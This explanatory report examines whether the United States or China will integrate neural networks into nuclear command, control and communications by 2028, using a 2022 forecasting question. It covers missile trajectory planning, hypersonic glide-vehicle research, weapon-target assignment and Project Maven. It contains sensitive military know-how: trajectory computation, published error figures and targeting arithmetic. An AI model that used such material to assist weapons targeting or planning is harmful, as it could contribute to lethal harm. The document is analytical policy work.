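# Will neural networks be part of US or Chinese nuclear command, control and communications by 2028?

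## The question and the system it asks about

In September 2022 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, and Metaculus, a platform that collects and scores forecasts, asked a team of professional forecasters whether the United States or China would integrate an artificial neural network into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) before 1 January 2028. The team's median forecast was 20% for the United States and 15% for China. NC3 is the collection of people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which leaders direct nuclear forces. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights learned from data rather than on rules written by hand.

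Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) published the two figures, with a short account of the reasoning behind them, in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*. Metaculus draws its professional forecasters from the top 2% of its users, and the median does not show how much their answers differed. IST had started from worst-case scenarios and worked back to the trends that would have to converge to produce them. It did this to inform confidence-building measures, the diplomatic steps by which rival states try to avoid misreading each other. All of this concerns software lower in the system, in the equipment that cleans up a radar signal or carries a message. It does not concern the launch decision, which the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 to keep under human control.

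### Five functions

American doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control, the President's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, from NC3. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls command and control the "ways" and NC3 the "means". The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the US government's handbook on nuclear weapons, lists five functions of NC3. The U.S. Air Force uses the same five, which it takes from a secret instruction of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, so only the headings are public.

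Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, explain what each heading covers:

- Situation monitoring: collecting and assessing information on friendly and enemy forces and on events of interest.
- Planning: writing and revising the plans for using nuclear weapons and other forces.
- Decision-making: the review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using or moving nuclear weapons.
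- Force direction: carrying out decisions to execute, terminate or disable, while preventing unauthorised use.
- Force management: assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces so that they stay ready.

All five are subject to a requirement that engineers call "always/never". The forces must always be able to carry out a presidential order, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without such an order. A change that helps with "always" can hurt "never", which is one reason the people who run NC3 are slow to change anything.

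In China, NC3 refers mainly to the software and applications of command-and-control systems, according to Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. This is narrower than the infrastructure the term covers in American usage. The published wording of the 2022 question does not define the term, but its list of functions includes radio modulation and anti-jamming, so the broad American sense is the natural one to apply to both countries. Somebody who judged China by Chinese usage could exclude, for example, a neural network in an early-warning radar.

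### One warning and one order

Suppose a single missile is launched from a silo in Asia toward North America. Within minutes, an infrared satellite detects the heat of its engines. Later, in the middle of its flight, ground radars in places such as Alaska and Greenland begin to track it. The Department of Defense divides the handling of such an event into surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. Surveillance is the detection itself. In correlation, computers and analysts combine the satellite detection with the radar track and any intelligence about the event. In warning, staff use automated displays and confirm what they see by voice with the sensor sites. In assessment, the commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, judges how likely it is that an attack is in progress.

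Some of this has long been automatic. Software raises an alert when the processed data exceed preset thresholds, such as a large enough heat signature. But Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) add in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that in the United States an alert requires at least two independent sensor systems. Under this two-sensor rule, also known as dual phenomenology, the sources should rely on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, because a fault or natural phenomenon that misleads one will seldom mislead the other. The assessment then goes to the President, the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs in an emergency conference. All of this must happen quickly, since even the first Soviet intercontinental missile, in 1957, could reach the continental United States in under thirty minutes.

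Orders travel the other way, starting with the President, who alone can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. A command centre then turns the decision into an emergency action message, an encrypted order to the forces. Existing software can compose and authenticate this message quickly once a human has decided. The message can come from the command centre in the Pentagon or the one in Nebraska that belongs to US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear operations. If both are destroyed, aircraft can take over. The message goes out over land lines, undersea cables, satellites that resist jamming, and relay aircraft. Submarines are hard to reach because seawater blocks most radio waves. About ten fixed stations around the world send them one-way broadcasts at very low frequency, which can reach a submarine some distance below the surface.

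The functions that IST and Metaculus listed fall at different points on these two paths. De-noising happens in the first minutes of the warning, when a sensor has to separate a missile from its background. Modulation and anti-jamming apply to transmitting the order. Target selection and trajectory planning happen largely before any crisis, when commands nominate and vet targets and planners match weapons to them. Modern planners also want to be able to revise those choices as events unfold.

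### Most of it is not only nuclear

In July 2025, Saltini and colleagues wrote that American nuclear command, control and communications includes "more than 200" ground, space and airborne systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), updated a month later, gives an estimate of 250, and Cortino and Murphy write of over 250 components. The figures probably differ more because of how the parts were counted than because the system grew.

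Most of these systems also do other work, which matters more for the forecast. Saltini and colleagues quote a 2015 finding by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, that some NC3 systems serve only the nuclear mission but most also support conventional missions. The Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites, which carry nuclear orders, also serve conventional forces. The Pentagon's command centre monitors both nuclear forces and ongoing conventional operations.

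So a neural network could enter NC3 without anyone intending it. For example, the Space Force, which operates those satellites, might add a learned interference filter to its terminals to help ships and army units. If the same terminals carry emergency action messages, the filter would then be part of a nuclear communications link. The published criteria don't require a nuclear purpose, but they also include no rule that a shared system counts in full.

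### What a neural network is, and what NC3 uses already

A neural network consists of many small arithmetic units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs (x) by adjustable weights (w), adds the results and another adjustable number (b), and passes the sum through a simple curve (f), so its output is y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. In training, a program feeds the network examples, measures how wrong its outputs are, shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The weights are also called parameters, and inference means using the trained network on new data. A large language model has billions or even trillions of parameters, while a network that cleans a radar return can be much smaller.

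NC3 has relied on a different kind of automation since the Cold War. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024), the United States and the Soviet Union both used rule-based systems, in which every operation follows a rule that a developer set. Such systems identify missile launches from sensor data, pass them to human operators for validation, help to transmit launch orders and assist with targeting. One rule might raise a flag if a spot stays above a certain brightness for five frames in a row. An engineer can read that rule, test it on either side of the limit and explain afterwards why it fired. A neural network might do the same job better, particularly on patterns that nobody thought to write a rule for, but its "rule" is spread over thousands or millions of weights and no one can read it off them.

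Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, note that security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. They tie this preference to determinism, the property that the same input always gives the same output. But a neural network whose weights stay frozen after training can also be deterministic, so determinism does not quite separate neural networks from the systems planners prefer. Neural networks are harder to predict on untested inputs, because testing them is a weaker guide to how they will handle new cases than testing a short written rule.

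"Artificial intelligence" includes rule-based programs, and "machine learning" includes statistical methods that don't use neural networks, such as decision trees fitted to data. A headline about AI in nuclear command can therefore be accurate without settling the 2022 question.

### Reading the criteria

To count, a neural network must be an essential component, "including in conjunction with, or to be verified by, legacy systems", in at least one listed function. A legacy system is the older, non-learning system that already does the job. The listed functions are missile trajectory planning, trajectory optimisation, target selection, target prioritisation, target optimisation, de-noising, modulation and anti-jamming. The cases below are invented to find where each clause becomes hard to apply.

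*Trajectory planning and optimisation.* A contractor trains a network to guess a good flight path, and a conventional solver refines the guess into the numbers that crews load into the missile. This should count, with the solver as the legacy check. A network inside the missile that corrects its course during flight is much more doubtful, because guidance is a different job from planning and the missile's own computer may not be part of NC3.

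*Target selection, prioritisation and optimisation.* A network scans satellite photographs and marks vehicles that look like mobile launchers, and officers decide which ones go on the target list. A strict judge would not count this in the category, because the officers select the targets. If the same program also ranks the vehicles by how soon each could fire, that is target prioritisation, even if an officer approves every line.

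*De-noising.* An early-warning system might use an ordinary filter to remove glare from an infrared image, then a neural network to label each remaining hot spot as a missile or a wildfire. Engineers would call the labelling classification rather than de-noising, but discarding wildfires does separate a wanted signal from irrelevant ones. This may be the most consequential ambiguity on the list, because much early-warning work is similar.

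*Modulation* is the way a message is written onto a radio wave, for example by varying its frequency. A submarine's receiver uses a neural network to recognise which scheme a faint signal follows, then decodes the signal with ordinary circuits. The network therefore identifies the modulation but doesn't perform it. The criteria list only the word "modulation", without specifying whether identifying it counts, so either ruling would be defensible.

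*Anti-jamming.* A satellite terminal uses a neural network to move its traffic away from interference, but the operators switch the network off whenever a nuclear message passes. This case should fail because the network does nothing for nuclear traffic, even though it sits inside NC3 equipment. Readers could not tell this from a newspaper report that "AI protects nuclear satellite terminals".

The criteria exclude AI used in wargaming simulations. Suppose a network plays the enemy in a STRATCOM exercise and keeps beating the American plan, so the planners reorder their real target list. The network has changed a war plan, but it is still excluded because it did so as a wargaming tool. If the planners then run it every time they revise the list, "wargaming" no longer describes how they are using it.

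An *essential component* need not be irreplaceable, because the criteria let a legacy system work alongside it. The sensible reading is that the function, as the military has fielded it, runs through the network. Suppose operators at a warning centre can press a button to see a network-cleaned image next to the standard one. No procedure requires them to use it, but after a year every shift leaves it on and the operators depend on it.

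In legacy verification, a network's cleaned radar track goes forward only if the old filter produces nearly the same track. Otherwise, the old filter's version is used. This should count, because the allowance for legacy systems was written for such arrangements, even though the network can hardly ever change the result. If the military instead runs the network beside the old filter for eighteen months and only logs its output, which is called shadow running, the network is not essential because nothing depends on it.

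Integration has to happen before 1 January 2028, and Metaculus judges it on credible public reporting up to 1 January 2038. If China's armed forces began trials of a network in November 2027 and accepted it into service the following March, Metaculus would have to decide which event counted as integration. If the first evidence that an American network had been working since 2026 came from an archive opened in 2040, the answer would still be no.

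Because of the second date, a published figure of 20% is the forecasters' probability that the United States integrates a network by 2028 and that the public learns of it within the next ten years. Integration alone must be at least as likely and could be much more likely. SIPRI (2026) surveyed AI in the nuclear systems of China, India and the United States and found so little official clarity that it had to rely on technical, media and industry reports. Whoever judges the question in 2038 may also have to rely on such reports.

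The list also omits decision support, meaning software that gathers information and suggests courses of action to commanders, although Saltini and colleagues expect strategic warning and decision support to be AI's main roles in NC3, with targeting secondary. IST and Metaculus published the list two months before ChatGPT appeared. Under these 2022 criteria, a language model that condensed intelligence reports for STRATCOM's commander probably wouldn't count unless it also chose or ranked targets, even though it would be a neural network central to nuclear decision-making.

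### Why the forecasters answered as they did

The forecasters expected any integration before 2028 to be limited, and most likely in de-noising and trajectory planning, where a parallel non-AI system could check the network's results. This reasoning still looks sound, since older methods can test the output of both tasks and neither puts the network close to the President's decisions. Later evidence offers limited support. Attendees at expert workshops described by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) broadly agreed that AI is already part of some nuclear command systems, mainly in early warning and signal processing (which includes de-noising), and that its use would keep spreading gradually. But they may not have meant neural networks, because early-warning software has used rule-based AI for decades.

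In the published account, the forecasters thought China was more likely than the United States to integrate a neural network, but they gave China the lower forecast. This is probably because integration had to be publicly reported to count. One forecaster rated Chinese integration as more probable than American integration but much less likely to come to light.

Their case for China was that its government has made AI a strategic priority and that it has fewer legacy systems in the way of new technology. Saltini and colleagues similarly describe China's NC3 as simpler and free of the burden of retrofitting Cold War hardware. Wehsener and colleagues call the forecasters' two reasons perceptions, and neither is evidence about any actual Chinese nuclear system. In the same exercise, the forecasters expected China to trail the United States slightly in arming uncrewed naval vessels because the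 Chinese military has historically been behind in developing and integrating technology. They did not explain why that history should matter for ships but not for NC3. Having fewer legacy systems could also make adoption harder, since a country with fewer old systems has fewer to check a new network against, and the forecasters found de-noising and trajectory planning plausible because of such a parallel check.

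## Planning missile trajectories

Trajectory planning is one of the two functions where the forecasters thought a neural network most plausible. It means computing a missile's path to its aim point and the settings that make the missile follow that path. The planner starts from the launch point, the aim point, the missile's properties (mass, thrust, drag) and any limits on timing. For example, two warheads aimed at neighbouring targets must arrive far enough apart in time that the first explosion doesn't wreck the second warhead. For a ballistic missile, the settings can be just a direction, a schedule for tilting over during the climb, and a time to shut down the engines. Planners usually also want the second-by-second path, to check that the flight stays within the missile's limits.

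### Headquarters, launcher and missile

In the United States, STRATCOM does much of this work at its headquarters, using a group of programs called the Integrated Strategic Planning and Analysis Network. Welsh (2014), in *Battle management working to improve nuclear scenario planning*, reports that one part of it exists to develop "fully executable nuclear plans" for national leaders, and that some of its software then dated from the 1980s. Newell, in *Battle Management tests USSTRATCOM deterrence software*, counts 17 applications from five contractors. These must work together, and testers cannot fully check that they do without real classified data.

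Some computing can also happen at the launcher. A silo does not move, so staff can work out the settings for its possible targets in advance and store them. A submarine or a truck-mounted launcher has to combine the target data with its own position. After launch, the missile's guidance computer measures the missile's motion and corrects departures from the planned path.

Planning is one of NC3's five functions, so planning trajectories at headquarters is part of NC3. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 5119.01C* (2007), a charter for managing the American system, describes that system as connecting the President to the forces that execute orders. By that description, the missile's computer is part of the weapon rather than NC3. The launcher's computer is harder to classify, but it is with the forces that execute the orders, so a neural network there would be weak grounds for answering yes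 to the 2022 question.

### Ballistic missiles

A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts. In the simplest textbook version, with a flat Earth and no air, its range is

R = v² sin 2θ / g

where v is the speed when the engines stop, θ is the angle above the horizon and g is the acceleration due to gravity. To plan a shot, one picks an angle, sets R to the distance of the target and solves for v. Because range depends on the square of the speed, any small percentage error in speed doubles in the range. A speed error of 0.01% gives a range error of 0.02%, or 2 km for a target 10,000 km away.

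The formula breaks down at that distance. At the best angle, 45 degrees, it gives a required speed of 9.9 km per second, more than the 7.9 km per second needed to orbit just above the ground. Because the Earth's surface curves away beneath the missile, about 7.2 km per second is enough. The curvature also makes the range more sensitive to speed. On an airless sphere that doesn't rotate, the same 0.01% error, now about 70 centimetres per second, moves the impact point by roughly 4 km.

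Real planning software must also account for thrust, drag, the Earth's rotation and its bulge at the equator. No simple formula covers all of these, so the software integrates numerically. It computes the forces on the missile at one instant, moves the missile forward by a small time step, and repeats these steps until impact. If the computed impact misses the aim point, the software adjusts the settings and runs the calculation again. An engineer can check the answer by halving the time step and seeing whether the result changes.

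The process takes seconds per trajectory, and researchers at Sun Yat-sen University and the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology tried to cut that to milliseconds. In *Real-Time Trajectory Prediction for Rocket-Powered Vehicle Based on Domain Knowledge* (2025), they ran a standard integration program on a grid of 599,508 combinations of launch latitude, launch height, direction, range and target height. They left out longitude because it doesn't affect the path on an idealised spinning Earth. They then trained three networks to predict the missile's position at each second, one each for the powered, coasting and re-entry phases, and a fourth to predict the first stage's shutdown time, the total flight time and the aiming direction.

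On 1,320 new cases, the networks' median error against the standard program was around 20 metres along the two main axes, and the largest error was around 200 metres. Training one network per phase cut the errors about tenfold. The networks produced 1,000 complete trajectories in 321 milliseconds.

That comparison is unfair to the standard program, which ran on an ordinary processor while the networks ran on a graphics processor. A headquarters could also speed up the standard program by spreading the work over more machines, since each trajectory can be calculated independently. If each one takes two seconds, 64 processor cores will finish 1,000 of them in about half a minute. The networks' accuracy may not carry over to intercontinental missiles, which fly for about half an hour, because no flight in the data lasted longer than 666 seconds. In the one trajectory that the researchers examined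 closely, the error grew to between 100 and 200 metres late in the flight, when accuracy matters most. That error may be tolerable for their purpose of quickly checking whether a plan for many missiles is feasible, but it makes the networks less suitable for calculating the settings that crews load into a nuclear missile.

The paper reviews a Chinese method from 2018 in which a network only guesses the initial values of the launch settings and a conventional search refines them. This looks like a better way to divide the work. The paper also reviews a 2012 method for missiles on mobile launchers that used polynomial fitting and the same kind of search, without a network.

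### Glide vehicles

A hypersonic glide vehicle rides a rocket to the edge of space, then separates and glides through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. It steers largely by banking, which tilts its lift to one side. Air as well as gravity affects its path for most of the flight, so the plan needs a bank angle for every moment, not just an initial speed and direction.

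Those angles have to keep the vehicle within limits on heating, air pressure and structural load. In the usual formula, heating rises with speed to the power 3.15, so a vehicle flying 10% faster at the same height heats up about 35% faster. Flying higher reduces the heating, but the thinner air provides less lift for turning. The path may also have to go around defended areas or neutral countries and still end at the right place, height and speed.

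An optimiser is a program that searches for the best path within such limits, for example the quickest or the one that absorbs the least heat. A common kind divides the path into a couple of hundred points and treats the vehicle's state and bank angle at each point as unknowns. It starts from a guess, replaces the nonlinear equations with simpler approximations near that guess, solves the simpler problem and repeats until the answer barely changes. This is slow because a change at any point affects every later one.

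Planning for these weapons took far longer than the computation alone. In 2019, Sandia National Laboratories, which builds experimental gliders for the US government, said that planning one test launch took weeks. It suggested that AI could in theory produce a flight plan in minutes for a human to review. It also wanted to cut 12 hours of calculation to a millisecond on a small onboard computer. Some of those weeks presumably went on test-specific work, such as range safety, which faster computation would not shorten.

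### How a network learns the job

Most of the research trains neural networks to imitate a slow optimiser. Engineers run the optimiser on hundreds or thousands of cases, then train a network on its answers until the network's answers are nearly the same. The trained network is fast because it performs a fixed number of multiplications and additions instead of searching for a solution. This method dates back to at least 2020, when *Real-Time Reentry Trajectory Planning of Hypersonic Vehicles*, a paper with a Cranfield University author, trained a network on optimised paths and used it to generate commands in real time.

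Imitation comes in two forms. In one, the network takes the vehicle's current state and outputs the next bank angle. A simulator or the real vehicle then moves forward one step, and the network runs again. Small errors can accumulate because each command is based on a state that earlier errors have shifted. In the other form, the network produces the whole path at once.

Reinforcement learning trains a network without recorded answers. The network tries commands in a simulator, which gives it points for reaching the target and takes points away for overheating or missing. Training then adjusts its weights to make high-scoring commands more likely. This can teach a network to handle situations where nobody has a good solution to copy, such as dodging an interceptor. But the training is complicated and may never settle on a good policy.

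Several groups therefore give the learned part a smaller role. *基于DDPG-LQR的高超声速飞行器时间协同再入制导* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to tune a conventional controller that keeps several gliders on paths timed to match. In *Trajectory Optimization for Reusable Launch Vehicles* (2025), a learned program adjusts the settings of a conventional search as it runs. This method took about one second per path, with an average error at the end point below 0.92%. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026), from the University of Arizona, places a shield between the network and the vehicle to block unsafe commands.

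### Two Chinese glide studies

The Rocket Force University of Engineering in Xi'an belongs to the branch of the Chinese military that operates its land-based missiles. In March 2026, the university's College of Missile Engineering and Northwestern Polytechnical University published *Reentry Trajectory Optimization of Hypersonic Vehicle Based on Multi-Strategy Improved WOA*. The team varied lift and drag by up to 20% and used an optimiser to compute 500 paths. They used 400 of these paths to train a neural network with a memory for earlier states, and kept the other 100 for testing. The network predicts the next bank angle from a short history of the flight.

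The network gave a command within 7 milliseconds, and the optimiser took 18.8 seconds to plan a whole path. A path in the study has about 200 steps, so the network would take roughly 1.4 seconds to produce one, making it about 13 times faster. Comparing a single command with a whole path would give a misleading figure of about 2,700 times.

When lift and drag differed from their expected values, the end point was off by up to 4.5% in height, 1.5% in longitude and 3.2% in latitude. If these are percentages of the coordinates themselves, a 3.2% error in latitude at 30 degrees north is about one degree, or more than 100 km. Later stages of guidance could correct some of that, but the result is far from a finished targeting solution. Dai, Cai and colleagues (2025), at the same university, had already tried a simpler network in *Real-time Reentry Trajectory Optimization Method for Hypersonic Vehicles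 Based on WOA-DNN* and also reported success in simulation.

Cheap rocket boosters vary in thrust, so a glider launched on one begins its glide at a slightly unpredictable height and speed and needs a new reference path. The second study, *Intelligent Trajectory Generation Method for Hypersonic Glide Vehicles* (2026), from Dalian University of Technology, used an optimiser to compute 2,500 paths for different starting heights and speeds, then trained a small network to produce a complete path from those two numbers. The network took 0.115 seconds, a hundredth of the optimiser's time. A more standard network that generated the path step by step took ten times as long and made far larger errors.

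The accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because nearly every test case had a training case one step away. The starting heights ranged from 65 to 70 km in 100-metre steps and the speeds from 5,500 to 6,000 metres per second in steps of 10, and the team picked 30% of the cases at random for testing. A stored table with ordinary interpolation might have done almost as well. The team also kept the starting longitude and latitude fixed and included no no-fly zones, leaving varied starting positions and no-fly zones to future work.

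Like the ballistic study, both glide studies were done only in simulation. The programs that generated the training data used essentially the same physics as those that tested the networks, so the tests could not reveal errors in that physics. Both studies also modelled the Common Aero Vehicle, an American concept whose published data researchers widely use, rather than a Chinese weapon. They are evidence that Chinese military and civilian engineers know how to build such networks, but not that China has fielded one.

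### Does headquarters need a network?

The strongest reason to use a neural network is that planners may have to redo many paths in a hurry if targets move or some launchers are lost. The U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) lists shorter planning times in a crisis as an aim of modernising STRATCOM's software. For gliders, computing 1,000 alternative paths at 18.8 seconds each takes over five hours on one processor, but would take about two minutes at the Dalian network's speed.

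But five hours on one processor is about five minutes on 64, and a headquarters can afford 64. *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station* (2025) gives the usual reason for using a neural network, that optimisers remain too demanding for a spacecraft's limited onboard computers. That argument applies to guidance aboard a missile, which falls outside NC3. On the ground, most of the time is spent finding the target, deciding to attack it and reviewing the plan, and calculating the path faster doesn't shorten any of these steps.

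Conventional methods are improving too. *Method for Constrained Computational Guidance and Control with Application to Hypersonic Entry* (September 2026) recalculates a glider's descent at intervals during flight without a neural network. *Efficient Trajectory Optimization for Hypersonic Glide Vehicles Based on Homotopy Analytical Propagation*, a Chinese paper, replaces much of the numerical computation with explicit formulas. Planners who distrust neural networks may soon have less reason to use them.

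A single run of a physics model can check a proposed path, which was part of the forecasters' case for this function. The check takes little computation compared with optimising a glider's path, but for a ballistic missile it is nearly the same calculation that the network was meant to avoid, so it would use up much of the time saved.

If a network does enter headquarters planning, the most sensible form is probably a warm start, in which the network gives a conventional optimiser its initial guess. This pairing should count under the 2022 criteria. The space station project used a warm start for Astrobee, a free-flying robot, by training a network on the optimiser's own solutions. A poor guess slows planning, but the optimiser still has to meet every limit before it accepts a path.

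Neural networks are most needed for planning the paths of glide weapons, whose nuclear role is least clear, and this weakens the case for a yes. Ballistic missiles carry most of both countries' long-range nuclear warheads, and their paths are already easy to compute. The American glide weapons of the past two decades were conventional. China's best-known glider, the DF-17, has a range of about 2,000 km. *China Seeks More "Penetrating" Hypersonic Missiles With AI-Enabled "Intercept Avoid"* cites a Chinese expert who says the DF-17's main purpose is to strike foreign bases and fleets in the Western Pacific, which conventional warheads can do.

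Osborn also writes that much of a glider's manoeuvring is programmed before flight, so the planning happens on the ground, where a neural network could count as part of nuclear command, control and communications. He doubts that published Chinese research on learned evasion has reached the DF-17 or the longer-range DF-27, and the evidence so far seems to support him.

Shared software is the most likely way around the difficulty in the United States. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, describes STRATCOM's planning system as covering all American strategic nuclear forces and some conventional ones. According to the Air Force's budget document, the modernised version should be able to take in future long-range strike weapons. The work has since moved into a programme that combines several older planning tools. HigherGov's *Strategic Mission Planning & Execution System (SMPES)*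 lists a request of $75.2 million for that programme in the 2026 fiscal year. If a contractor added a neural network there for a conventional glider, the network would be part of the system that produces the nuclear plans. Like the interference filter that operators switch off for nuclear messages, it should not count unless a nuclear trajectory depended on it.

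## Selecting and ranking targets

Choosing aim points is a separate part of nuclear planning from working out trajectories. Three of the eight functions in the 2022 question concern it: target selection, prioritisation and optimisation. The forecasters did not pick any of them as a likely place for a neural network. But since then, military use of AI has grown most visibly in targeting, as American commanders now routinely use AI targeting software in conventional wars.

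### Finding, ranking and assigning

Selecting and ranking targets has three steps. In identification, analysts search satellite pictures, radar images, intercepted signals and written reports for things worth attacking, and record what each one is and where it is. In ranking, planners decide how much each target matters. In weapon assignment, they decide which weapons to aim at which targets, then group the targets into bomber sorties and into packages for missiles that carry several warheads.

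The most natural use for a neural network here is identifying targets. Engineers train it on thousands of labelled images, and it then gives each new image a label and a score, such as "mobile launcher, 0.87". Because launchers are rare, most of its detections can be false even if it is accurate. Suppose it examines a million image tiles, of which 100 contain a launcher. If it catches 99% of the launchers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the empty tiles, it will produce 99 correct detections and about 1,000 false ones. An analyst then has about 1,100 tiles to check instead of a million, but only about one in eleven shows a launcher.

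Ranking is harder to learn because there are no right answers to train on, since nobody has a record of nuclear wars that shows which targets mattered. Engineers would have to use planners' past rankings, which would teach the network to copy the planners, or simulated wars, whose results depend on the simulation's assumptions. Saltini and colleagues suggest ranking targets by threat level, strategic importance and current position. A rule-based program can combine these using fixed weights that an officer can read and argue about, so it isn't clear what a network would add.

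Weapon assignment is mostly arithmetic, and conventional software is already good at it.

### Two weapons and two targets

Mathematicians call this last step the weapon-target assignment problem. Each target i has a value vᵢ, and the planner looks for the assignment that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ vᵢ × (1 − sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the probability that target i survives. If each weapon has a chance p of destroying a target, and one weapon's failure doesn't make another's more likely, a target attacked by n weapons survives with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

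Suppose a planner has two weapons, each with a 0.7 chance of destroying its target, and two targets worth 10 and 6. Sending one weapon to each target gives an expected value destroyed of 0.7 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 11.2. Sending both to the more valuable target gives it a 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91 chance of being destroyed, for an expected value of 9.1. The planner should split the weapons, because the second adds 4.2 on the other target but only 2.1 on the more valuable one, which the first has probably already destroyed.

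Suppose the target worth 6 is an inflatable decoy worth nothing. Splitting the weapons then yields 7, while doubling up still yields 9.1. A solver given the value 6 will split them anyway and report 11.2. Rerunning the solver or checking it with another one will give the same wrong answer, because the error is in the input.

A planner can allow for decoys by multiplying the target's value by the probability q that it is real. Splitting the weapons then yields 7 + 4.2q, which exceeds 9.1 only if q is above 0.5. If a network gives the object a score of 0.6 and the solver uses that as q, it will split the weapons. The score is a sound estimate of q only if about six in ten objects with that score are real, a property engineers call calibration. Networks are often overconfident about images unlike those they trained on, and an enemy who builds decoys has an incentive to produce such images.

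The forecasters' argument that a legacy system could check a network's work holds for assigning weapons to targets, but not for the identification score. If a network proposes an assignment, a conventional solver can compare it with its own in seconds. When the weapons are identical, the solver can find the best assignment by assigning them one at a time, each where it adds most. Mixed weapons make the problem much harder, but standard methods still come close to the best answer with hundreds of weapons. Checking the identification score requires another look at the object, preferably with a different kind of sensor.

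### From fixed plans to adaptive planning

For most of the Cold War, the United States had one master plan for nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). The National Security Archive (2020) has published a declassified Joint Chiefs of Staff report from the 1961 Berlin crisis that sets out the plan's targets and the enormous destruction it would have caused. Revising the plan generally took eighteen months. That was tolerable while the targets were cities, airfields and silos, which don't move.

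In the 1980s the Soviet Union put intercontinental missiles on trucks and trains, and American officials began to worry about these "relocatable targets." In a memo published in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, one official complained that a Pentagon report on the subject was vague and that a long-term solution would be very expensive.

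DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Survivable, Adaptive Planning Experiment (SAPE) in 1988. It aimed to cut the time needed to revise the SIOP, the US nuclear war plan, from eighteen months to three days, and to retarget weapons from eight hours to three minutes, which would have let planners retarget during an enemy strike (Roland, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). SAPE was also meant to turn reconnaissance data into nuclear targeting plans for B-2 bomber crews, partly to target Soviet mobile missiles (Geist and Lohn, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, 2018).

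SAPE was to do this with expert systems, the leading form of AI at the time, which followed rules drawn from the knowledge of human specialists. Researchers had already built a prototype that ranked enemy airfields, chose targets on them, matched weapons to the targets and replanned when an officer changed something. Even if the military had fielded SAPE, it would not have met the 2022 criteria, because it contained no neural network. The military did field a related DARPA project that planned transport with expert systems, and used it in 1990 to move an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf.

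STRATCOM made much slower progress with its nuclear plans. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it cut the time needed to produce the SIOP from 18 months to 15 in the 1990s and hoped to reach six. Even six months is about sixty times as long as SAPE's goal. The savings came from replacing a mainframe with networked workstations and merging 24 databases into one. Testers who tried the new missile-planning software in 1997 found no major problems, though their complaints included document production and the software's complexity. Much of the 18 months evidently went on moving data between systems and producing paperwork, which a better ranking algorithm would not have sped up.

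In 2003, the Los Angeles Times reported that STRATCOM was adding countries and types of target to its planning, along with software to prepare options for the president faster. The modernised planning system was supposed to handle both deliberate planning, done in peacetime, and adaptive planning, which produces new options as events unfold. According to Saltini and colleagues, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear policy, lists "adaptive nuclear planning" among the functions of nuclear command, control and communications, while the older list has only "planning".

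Saltini and colleagues describe what AI could do in such a system. New intelligence would update the target database, and software would reorder the list and prepare the technical details of a strike. Officers would see the data behind each priority and could override it. Approved changes would then go out to the forces, and pictures of the results would be used in the next ranking. They infer much of this from open sources and from conventional warfare in Ukraine and Israel, so it describes what STRATCOM might want rather than what it has.

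They also consider it highly likely that integration is already underway, partly because the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic have been working with US nuclear weapons laboratories. That work is weak evidence about targeting, because the laboratories design and maintain warheads, while STRATCOM plans their use. The companies described the work as research on nuclear security and tests of what their models can do in the nuclear domain.

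### Maven in conventional war

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to intelligence data. Its main product today is the Maven Smart System, with the software company Palantir as lead integrator. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) describes the system as combining sensor and intelligence feeds in one interface, where users identify targets, compare responses and follow the results. Haqqin.az's *ИИ в деле* (2026), a summary of American press reports, adds that it can spot missile launchers, mark priority targets and suggest which weapon to use. Maven performs these tasks for conventional strikes.

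American forces used Maven in strikes on Iran in early 2026, and in March the Pentagon decided to adopt it more widely, according to Infostart's *Már a mesterséges intelligenciát is hadrendbe állítja az amerikai hadsereg* (2026). Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reported that more than 100,000 people were using it by September.

Most of the published performance figures are about speed. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) cites the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who counts more than 179 data feeds into the system. She says it could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, and 5,000 a day afterwards. An officer who spent one minute on each of 5,000 targets would need 83 hours. Manson describes an artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept,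 accept, accept", with little idea why the software had flagged each target. Palantir says that humans select and approve every target, but this can be true even when they approve targets the way this targeter did. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, is therefore a serious concern for these tools.

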